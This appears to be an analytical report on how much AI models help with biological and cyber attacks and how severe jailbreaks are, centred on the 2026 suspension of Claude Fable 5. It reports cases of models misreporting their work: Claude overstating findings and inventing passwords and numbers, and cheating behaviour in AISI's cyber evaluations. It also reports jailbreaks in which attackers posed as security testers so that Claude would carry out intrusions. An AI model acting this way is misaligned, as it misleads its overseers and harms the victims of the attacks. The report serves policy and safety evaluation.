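The novices also had trouble getting good advice. In the DNA task, models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a trained biologist might have noticed. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. The people who used models most did no better in the cell task than those who used them least, and 40% never showed a model a photograph of their work, an obvious way to find out what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues had given everyone four hours of training in using chatbots, whereas some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had tested language models before.

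OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had devised changes that made one DNA assembly procedure 79 times as efficient. Improving a procedure isn't the same as teaching a beginner to carry it out, but the novices very likely failed to draw out all the help the models could have given, and may have missed much of it.

If an attacker's overall chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each step, tripling the chance of getting the method right would triple the chance of finishing. The laboratory results make an effect that large unlikely. Either something other than the knowledge that benchmarks test held most participants back, or the control group was able to find what it needed in eight weeks with a search engine. The model group's faster progress with cells fits the second explanation, in which models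 mainly saved time.

For novices, the evidence so far favours the sceptics who say that information isn't the main barrier, at least for models from 2025. It doesn't show that they are right about people who already have laboratory skills. A model's mistakes are less of a problem for skilled people, who also need less of the help that a model can't give.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's newer tests focus on trained people. The company sorts its models by two capability thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological.

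A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare, world-leading experts whose skill is currently the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team could develop one from start to finish without recruiting such an expert.

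Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treats the underlying model as having CB-1 capabilities, partly by default. Anthropic finds it difficult to be fully confident about whether a model passes CB-1, and would assume that one this strong does unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also believes that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is consistent with falling short of CB-2, because a model can make a team of experts faster and more likely to succeed without being able to replace the best of them.

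#### The evidence for expert uplift

The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease using Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs produced better work than every specialist pair, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The experts who graded the work estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

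The result is impressive if true, but it comes from only six pairs, and nobody did the task without the model. The specialists may have performed worse than usual over the two days. The estimate of 40 to 95 days is also a judgement, not a measurement, much like GAO's estimate of the time its investigators saved.

In another trial, five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced model user, planned a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Self-reports are weak evidence, because people can feel a model has helped them a lot when it has mainly saved them typing. Unlike that trial, a chemical weapons trial had a comparison group, but it was tiny. Seven PhD chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group.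 The resulting plans looked plausible on paper but depended on untested physics and production at a scale the model couldn't help the chemists reach.

An earlier trial, for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. PhD-level biologists with access to a model scored 0.64 on their plans, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The graders didn't consider even the best plan fully workable.

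Anthropic's testers also found that the model was more useful to people who already knew more. It was good at combining published research from several fields, and some reviewers thought that few people could have given them the same help on demand. But it rarely produced new ideas, tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. It also presented invented numbers as confidently as real ones, so users could only tell them apart by working them out again, which an expert can do but a novice usually can't.

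This fits the laboratory trial, where novices had trouble with errors they couldn't recognise. It also suggests that scientists will get a dangerous amount of help from a model before beginners do. There are far fewer scientists, but they start with a much better chance of success, so the same relative uplift adds more expected harm per attempt.

Anthropic did not put Mythos 5 above CB-2 because the model was weak at generating ideas and judging plans, and because models have generally done worse in real work than in short, well-defined tests. Anthropic also couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. The trials with trained scientists, who seem to benefit most from a model's help, all took place on paper, so it is still unknown how much a model would help them in a laboratory.

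#### Later models

Anthropic has since reached similar conclusions about other models. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and places Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, in the same range "with some uncertainty". It thinks the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons, but is uncertain about this too.

These classifications are decisions about how cautious to be, though people often read them as measurements. Anthropic treats a model as CB-1 when it isn't willing to assume the model is safe, even if no one has seen a science graduate make a weapon with it. The only large laboratory trial found no significant benefit on its main measure, and it tested older models. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would do a lot to show whether Anthropic's caution about novices is justified.

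### Was the model jailbroken?

The argument about jailbreaks depends on what a person gains by bypassing a public model's safeguards, which most of these trials did not test.

| Trial | What the model group used |
|---|---|
| Attack planning by 36 people, 2024 | Public models with safeguards |
| GPT-4 trial with 100 people, 2024 | A research version with fewer restrictions |
| Weapons planning with Opus 4, 2025 | A version with safeguards removed |
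| Biology questions, 57 novices | Public models with safeguards |
| Laboratory work, 153 novices | Models with classifiers switched off |
| Biological and chemical attack planning with Mythos 5 | An earlier version with safeguards removed |
| Crop disease exercise with Mythos 5 | The final Mythos 5 |

None of these trials compared people using a guarded model with people using the same model and a jailbreak. The closest to a direct test is a preliminary trial that Anthropic ran in 2025 with a newly discovered jailbreak. In its safeguards report, Anthropic took the result as further evidence that even a successful jailbreak can make a model considerably less useful.

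The same report describes a public contest to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an early set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, averaging about 50 hours each. Graders counted how many expected details each answer contained. The jailbroken answers contained fewer than answers from a model without safeguards on seven of the eight questions, and about 30% fewer over all eight. Part of the gap arose because contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed. The gap would probably be smaller today, since Zhu and colleagues found that the best jailbreaks reduced the strongest models' ability almost not at all.

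A trial with safeguards removed is therefore a fair guide to how much help a very good jailbreak could release, but an overestimate for a poor one. It doesn't show how much the bypass adds, because the control group had no model rather than a guarded one. In the Opus 4 trial, scores rose from 25% without the model to 63% with safeguards removed. If people with the guarded Opus 4 would have scored 50%, a perfect bypass would have added 13 points, and the other 25 would have been available to anyone with an account. If they would have scored 30%, the bypass would have added 33 points. Anthropic didn't test the guarded model in this way, so either could be true.

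The biology question study tested guarded models, but its tasks were different, so it can't fill the gap. It suggests that guarded models already give a large part of the help on dual-use questions. A guarded model would presumably withhold much more if asked for an explicit weapons plan, so a bypass would matter more.

In 2025 Anthropic measured uplift against the tools that people had in 2023, before there were strong open-weight models. This baseline is sensible for tracking how much danger AI has added in total, but wrong for premise 4, which concerns what attackers could get elsewhere now, including from open models. A model could therefore pass CB-1 by a wide margin even if jailbreaking it would add little to what attackers can already get.

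How much a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds depends on the request. When the model's new biology classifiers block a question in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. For a legitimate-looking research question, a bypass therefore adds only the difference between the two models. On the practical virology test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, a difference of 0.09, while experts averaged about 0.22. If the request were plainly about a weapon, Opus 4.8 should block it too, so a bypass would give the user everything the stronger model could add.

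A well-funded state might not need a jailbreak. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of using Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights. The company has no indication that such states are making this a priority. Stronger classifiers would not prevent the theft of weights. They matter more for a small group with some scientific training, which could make good use of the model's expert advice but has no realistic way to steal the weights.

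## Cyberattacks: when the model does the work itself

The biology trials mostly ended with a written plan that someone would still have had to carry out in a laboratory. In a cyberattack, the model can carry out the plan itself. Given suitable software tools, it can search a network for weaknesses, try to exploit one, read the result and choose the next step without supervision. It often gets feedback on a step within seconds, and nobody has to buy supplies or learn a manual skill.

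The argument that the information is public therefore matters less here. Many hacking tools are public too, but an attacker who knows how to use them may not have time to attack more than one or two targets. A bypassed model can do much of the work. Suppose an intrusion takes a skilled person 100 hours and a model does 85 hours of that work. The person can then attempt between six and seven intrusions in the time one used to take. Even if the model doesn't improve the odds of any single attempt, the number of successful attacks rises in proportion. A single intrusion usually does far less damage than a pandemic would, so much of the added harm comes from the number of attempts.

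### What models achieved on simulated networks

AISI tests this ability on simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take an expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

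AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that one before.

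GPT-5.5's result matters more for jailbreak risk than Mythos Preview's because only GPT-5.5 was available to anyone. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. Until OpenAI updated the safeguards, an ordinary customer with that jailbreak would have had a model that could sometimes take over a small network on its own.

The simulation is easier than most real attacks. It starts after the attacker has got into the network, it has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Later in the year, two of OpenAI's Astra models took over a defended network, which partly answers that question, though that network had no human defenders either.

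Other problems with the tests could bias the results in either direction. AISI capped how much text a model could process on each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap, so the results probably understate what a patient attacker could achieve. But AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations. Some scores may therefore reflect shortcuts that wouldn't exist on a real network.

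AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year rather than nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six of the test's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can't tell how much longer a task the model could complete.

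### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known real case is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them.

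The attackers built a system around Claude Code that ran several copies of Claude at once. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved each move from exploration to attack, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, preparing to exploit it and exploring the system behind it. A person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on their part.

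Claude's training should have made it refuse. The attackers got around this training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. This was a jailbreak in the sense used here, though not a technically sophisticated one, since an honest security tester would say much the same. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its length and intensity. It then spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them, but by then some of the intrusions had succeeded.

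The bypass probably gave this group extra labour more than new abilities. Anthropic calls the group well resourced, and it relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, so it could presumably have attacked the same targets with more people or more time. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could now potentially mount attacks on this scale. That is plausible, but this campaign doesn't show it, because professionals designed and supervised the system.

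Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as new discoveries. The attackers had to check its claims, which used up some of the time it saved them.

The 80% to 90% figure warrants caution because Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted the work. If it counted actions, the share would exaggerate Claude's contribution, since routine scanning takes a huge number of simple actions and choosing a target takes only one. Anthropic also cites the request rate, which reached several per second, as proof that the model was working autonomously. That rate rules out a person typing each request, but ordinary scanning software has worked faster than people for decades. The report also names no victims and gives no technical traces that other companies could use to look for the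 same intruders.

Outsiders have accused Anthropic of exaggeration before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined that charge for Mythos Preview, using about fifteen benchmarks and the experience of companies that had tried the model. It concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the GTG-1002 claims in the same way, because the main evidence is in Anthropic's own records. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits if people think AI attacks are formidable, although admitting that spies had used its product was unflattering.

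Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much more the group achieved by using the model. The group succeeded against a handful of 30 targets, and the same people might have done better or worse by hand.

### Criminal cases from 2026

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found that someone had used Claude Code and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to help break into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the stolen data included tax and voter information. Gambit described a single attacker, although Live Science refers to a small group.

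Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) puts the theft at 150 gigabytes and 195 million citizen records. The theft was enormous, but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records must include duplicates, people who have died, or other entries that don't each match a living citizen.

The attacker did have to bypass Claude's safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude first warned about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. As in the espionage campaign, the attacker claimed to be doing legitimate work. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that the attacker posed as a participant in a bug bounty programme, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic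 later banned the accounts.

It is harder to establish what the bypass added. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* lists outdated security as a significant factor, so a competent hacker with ordinary tools could probably have got into at least some of the agencies. The attacker also did part of the work by hand. Gambit found that AI greatly shortened the early stages of the attack, and TechRadar reports that Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the remote commands. That percentage has the same weakness as Anthropic's because it doesn't account for how difficult the commands were.

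AI probably helped most with the volume of work. The attacker used GPT-4.1 to turn data from 305 internal servers into 2,597 structured reports. A team of analysts could have done this without AI, but a lone criminal would have struggled to read it all. This step probably didn't require jailbreaking a leading model, because an open-weight model can summarise documents too.

The attacker might have found it harder to carry out the intrusions themselves with an open model at the time. The sources don't identify which Claude model the attacker used, but Opus 4.5 was the strongest available when the campaign began. In AISI's tests, no open-weight model got as far through a simulated network as Opus 4.5 until GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. If the attacker used Opus 4.5, the jailbreak would have given them that ability about half a year before an open model could. Someone attempting the same attack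 today could download a comparable model instead of jailbreaking Claude.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a series of thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider. An affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another attack, the criminals went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

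Anthropic acknowledges that such criminals searched the internet for badly protected systems long before AI, but says AI has made their attacks larger and more severe because a model can quickly make sense of an unfamiliar system. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't measure how long similar thefts took before. It also doesn't make clear which requests, if any, required a jailbreak. The thefts are therefore good evidence that criminals benefit from AI, but weaker evidence that they benefit from bypassing its safeguards.

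The same report includes a clearer example of a model doing work that people used to do. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild it when they did. Each new detection used to give defenders time while the attackers rewrote their tools, but defenders gain much less time if agents can do the rewriting.

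#### Does skill still matter?

Anthropic concludes from these cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In CyberScoop's summary, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. This seems too strong, because Anthropic chose the most notable operations it had found and says they aren't typical. People who tried something similar and failed probably wouldn't be among them, so we can't tell from these cases how far a typical beginner gets.

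Attackers may still need skill, but of a different kind. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk users in how well they coordinate the work, not in their technical skill. Learning to coordinate several AI agents is probably easier than acquiring a decade of hacking experience, and ready-made public software for running such agents makes it easier still.

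Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the eight months that the misuse report covers, and it credits the additional safeguards on these models. The safeguards may well have helped, but Fable 5 had been generally available for only about two months by the end of August, and some misuse may have gone undetected. The criminals also did a great deal of damage with Anthropic's weaker models. Better safeguards on the strongest model prevent only the additional damage that criminals would have done with it.

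### Why security work is hard to separate from attacks

Companies that want to fix a software flaw and criminals who want to exploit it both have to find it first. Anthropic divides security requests to Fable 5 into four categories based on this overlap.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's systems with permission | Block for now |
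| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The second category includes much of the routine work of professional security testers. Anthropic blocks it for now because it cannot confirm who has permission.

Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding security flaws that other widely available models would miss, but wants it to find the rest so that people can fix them. This follows from the substitution argument, but it is awkward to apply. A classifier that reads a request has to estimate how hard the flaw will be to find before anyone knows what it is. The cutoff also has to change whenever another company releases a better model.

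Anthropic is stricter about writing exploits than about finding flaws, and blocks automatic exploit generation. The evidence on Mythos Preview supports treating the two abilities differently. On Epoch AI's index, which mostly measures how well models write exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It is less clear whether it was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws found at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered participating companies and other defenders up to $100 million in credits, so they may have found more simply because they searched much harder.

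The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that GPT-5.5 is generally available and that a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more work from the user. If so, blocking ordinary flaw-finding on one model inconveniences its honest users and does little to hinder attackers.

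It is better to restrict exploit-writing, but defenders need it too. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw was real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tried the model, found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first. A model that can't write exploits may leave its users with a long list of possible flaws and no quick way to rank them.

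#### The case for looser limits

Security researchers have long held that finding flaws and responsibly disclosing them helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government has taken a similar position. Anthropic cites both positions to explain why it doesn't block all flaw-finding. Palo Alto Networks estimated that leading models gave it the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) in under three weeks. If that estimate is roughly right, a safeguard that stops such work leaves flaws unfixed months longer than necessary.

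Limits also hinder honest users more than dishonest ones. An honest tester who is refused will probably stop or apply for permission, while a criminal can lie, look for a jailbreak or use an open-weight model. Most people who ask about security are presumably not criminals, so even an accurate classifier will block more honest requests than malicious ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the others. It will block 990 malicious requests and 49,950 honest ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests will be honest.

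Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier it added to Fable 5 after the government's intervention in June flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It argues that the strictest limits cover work that helps attackers far more than defenders, and that the wide safety margin let it offer the model's other abilities to everyone. As with biology questions, Anthropic sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an honest user often loses only the difference in ability between the two models.

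The documented attacks also support Anthropic's position. The Chinese group claimed to be security testers, and the attacker in Mexico claimed to be hunting for bugs. A model that relaxed its limits for anyone who made such a claim would have relaxed them for both. Looser limits are much easier to justify when someone has checked the user's identity and authority, as Anthropic has tried to do by giving Mythos 5 to selected partners. But this approach helps large companies more than it helps volunteers who maintain free software or a hospital's two-person IT department. These smaller groups may need the help most and have the hardest time getting approved.

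Checking users isn't a complete solution either. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole the keys that several victims used to access AI models, and used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a security company with relaxed limits had its key stolen, the thief would get those limits too and wouldn't need a jailbreak.

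## How severe is a jailbreak? The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so people can disagree about whether a jailbreak that unblocks it is harmless or alarming. In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak of this kind that Anthropic considers minor. The two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, and several organisations have since tried to create one.

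### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the less guarded version for trusted partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday evening and Friday morning, Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials, and officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Amazon had something to lose by raising the alarm, since it is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and The Next Web (2026) notes that the shutdown affected Amazon's own cloud platform. "It's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential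 security risks," an Amazon spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company doesn't share the details of such discussions.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that such a letter tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so late that night it shut off both models for everyone.

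An export licence is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because Americans could still have used the jailbroken model. But the letter stated a broader concern. Kim (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that Lutnick warned of use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. That would explain why the controls also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass.

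Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders first learned of it from Anthropic. Within a week, a congressional letter to Lutnick said the action appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

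### What each side said

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that "a highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" had found the jailbreak while testing Fable, the Miami Herald reports. According to Sacks, the administration then asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and "Dario refused." He said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. In a post quoted by Reece (2026), Sacks described what the administration had asked for as "a reasonable safety request" and said Anthropic's reaction was very much at odds with its image as a safety-minded company.

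Anthropic said on 12 June that the authorities had not identified specific concerns, but that it understood they believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. According to CNAS, Anthropic described the evidence as "verbal" and the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) presents both accounts.

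These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company that has heard only a spoken description of a jailbreak can't easily fix it, and may not want to withdraw its best product because of a description alone. Officials who have just heard from six companies may take a request for proof as a refusal. Neither side has published a record of the conversation, so it isn't clear whether Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak, refused to withdraw the model, or disputed that there was anything to fix. Anthropic built a fix over the next two weeks, so it was willing to by then.

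### What the bypass unblocked

Anthropic published a fuller account on 30 June, after reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, known as a proof of concept. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centred on the model's ability to write such code. It adds that security teams often use proofs of concept to understand and fix flaws.

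Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. It reports that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the proof of concept could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, its small model from the previous year. If this is right, the jailbreak would have given an attacker nothing they couldn't get from a freely downloadable model.

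Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It doesn't report how many attempts each model needed, how many false alarms each one raised, or how much the testers told the models about where to look. Confirming a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program, so a weaker model that "could identify" a vulnerability might be much less useful to an attacker than Fable 5.

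Anthropic's conclusion has some outside support. The security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the jailbreak as "minor" at most, though Techzine concedes that it knows little about the specifics.

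A larger gap is that Anthropic's tests cover only Amazon's report. According to CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too. Nobody has described those findings publicly. Those researchers may have used the same method, or found something short of a jailbreak, but the government could have been reacting to more than Anthropic tested.

### How the controls ended

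Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a variation designed to avoid it.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who should not have them. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

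Lutnick's wording implies that the risk had fallen since 12 June. The new classifier is the obvious explanation for Fable 5. But according to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Lutnick's own department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This makes the original decision harder to understand. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, either the department acted before asking its own experts or it was worried about something other than the safeguards' general strength, such as a single serious hole.

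### Had anyone found a universal jailbreak?

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Yet according to CNAS, the model card Anthropic published with Fable 5 reports that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. These statements seem contradictory but may describe different things.

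Whether a jailbreak is universal depends on the range of requests it unblocks, but the institute's result, as CNAS describes it, is about how long the jailbreak keeps working. A technique could work over hundreds of steps and still unblock only one kind of task, which would make it narrow even if it was useful for a long attack. The two statements are therefore consistent if the Fable 5 jailbreak unblocked only a limited range of requests. CNAS calls the institute's GPT-5.5 jailbreak universal but doesn't use the word for the one on Fable 5.

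That is the most natural reading, but it isn't certain. Anthropic might instead have fixed the jailbreak before the release, and so not have counted it against the released model. Either way, "no universal jailbreak" is less reassuring than it sounds, because experts may still have gotten harmful help from the model, even in long conversations.

Later testing gives limited support to Anthropic's position. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), neither FAR.AI's random search nor the attacks its expert put together found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But FAR.AI's fixed list of attacks is only a minimal test.

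### The safety margin

Anthropic calls Amazon's bypass minor because it thinks the bypass stayed within the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the margin is supposed to work.

Suppose that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and that only requests with a true score of 80 or more could help with a serious attack. A developer who blocks requests scored at 80 or above has no safety margin. A jailbreak that makes any request look 15 points safer would let through dangerous requests with true scores below 95. If the developer blocks requests scored at 50 or above, the same jailbreak would only let through requests with true scores below 65. The user would get answers that the classifier should have blocked, but none that could help with a serious attack.

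A stronger jailbreak, one that made requests look 40 points safer, would still get a request with a true score of 85 past both thresholds. A wide margin protects well against casual attempts, which are probably the majority, but less well against an attacker who keeps refining a prompt until it gets past the classifier.

In the example, the margin blocks every request that scores between 50 and 80, although none of them is dangerous. Anthropic expected these false alarms to frustrate users, and Techzine called frustration "pretty much guaranteed" because the margin now covers some clearly benign uses.

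The new classifier also made Fable 5 worse for programmers, even though the jailbreak that prompted it gave attackers nothing by Anthropic's account. It flagged more harmless debugging, which Anthropic lists among the benign uses that its classifiers are not meant to block. The weaker Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, which may matter little to a user with a simple bug but deprives one with a hard bug of the stronger model they chose.

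A wide margin also gives people more to jailbreak. Every successful bypass is worrying if a developer blocks only dangerous requests, but if it also blocks thousands of harmless ones, many bypasses will reach only those. An outsider who sees the model answer a question it had just refused can't tell which kind of bypass it is. Anthropic's caution may have contributed to the alarm in June this way, since a less guarded model might have answered Amazon's requests without anyone calling it a jailbreak.

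#### Did Amazon's bypass stay within the margin?

Most of it probably did. Anthropic puts finding flaws that other models can already find in its low-risk category, which overlaps with the margin.

The proof of concept is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and aims to block it, and its exception for things that other models can do covers only finding flaws, not exploiting them. Under these categories, which Anthropic published only after the dispute, it seems the safeguards should have blocked code that shows how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic nevertheless describes everything in the report as routine defensive work.

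A proof of concept may only crash a program to show that a flaw is real, while an attacker needs code that takes control of somebody else's computer and avoids detection. Anthropic is probably right that this proof of concept was harmless, since Haiku 4.5 could write it. But officials had some reason to be concerned if they had heard that Fable 5 would not write exploits and then learned that it had written one.

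### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic argues that the dispute arose partly because developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. In early July it published a draft standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is working on the scale with partners that include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which reported the bypass.

The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

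- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good parts.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
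- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
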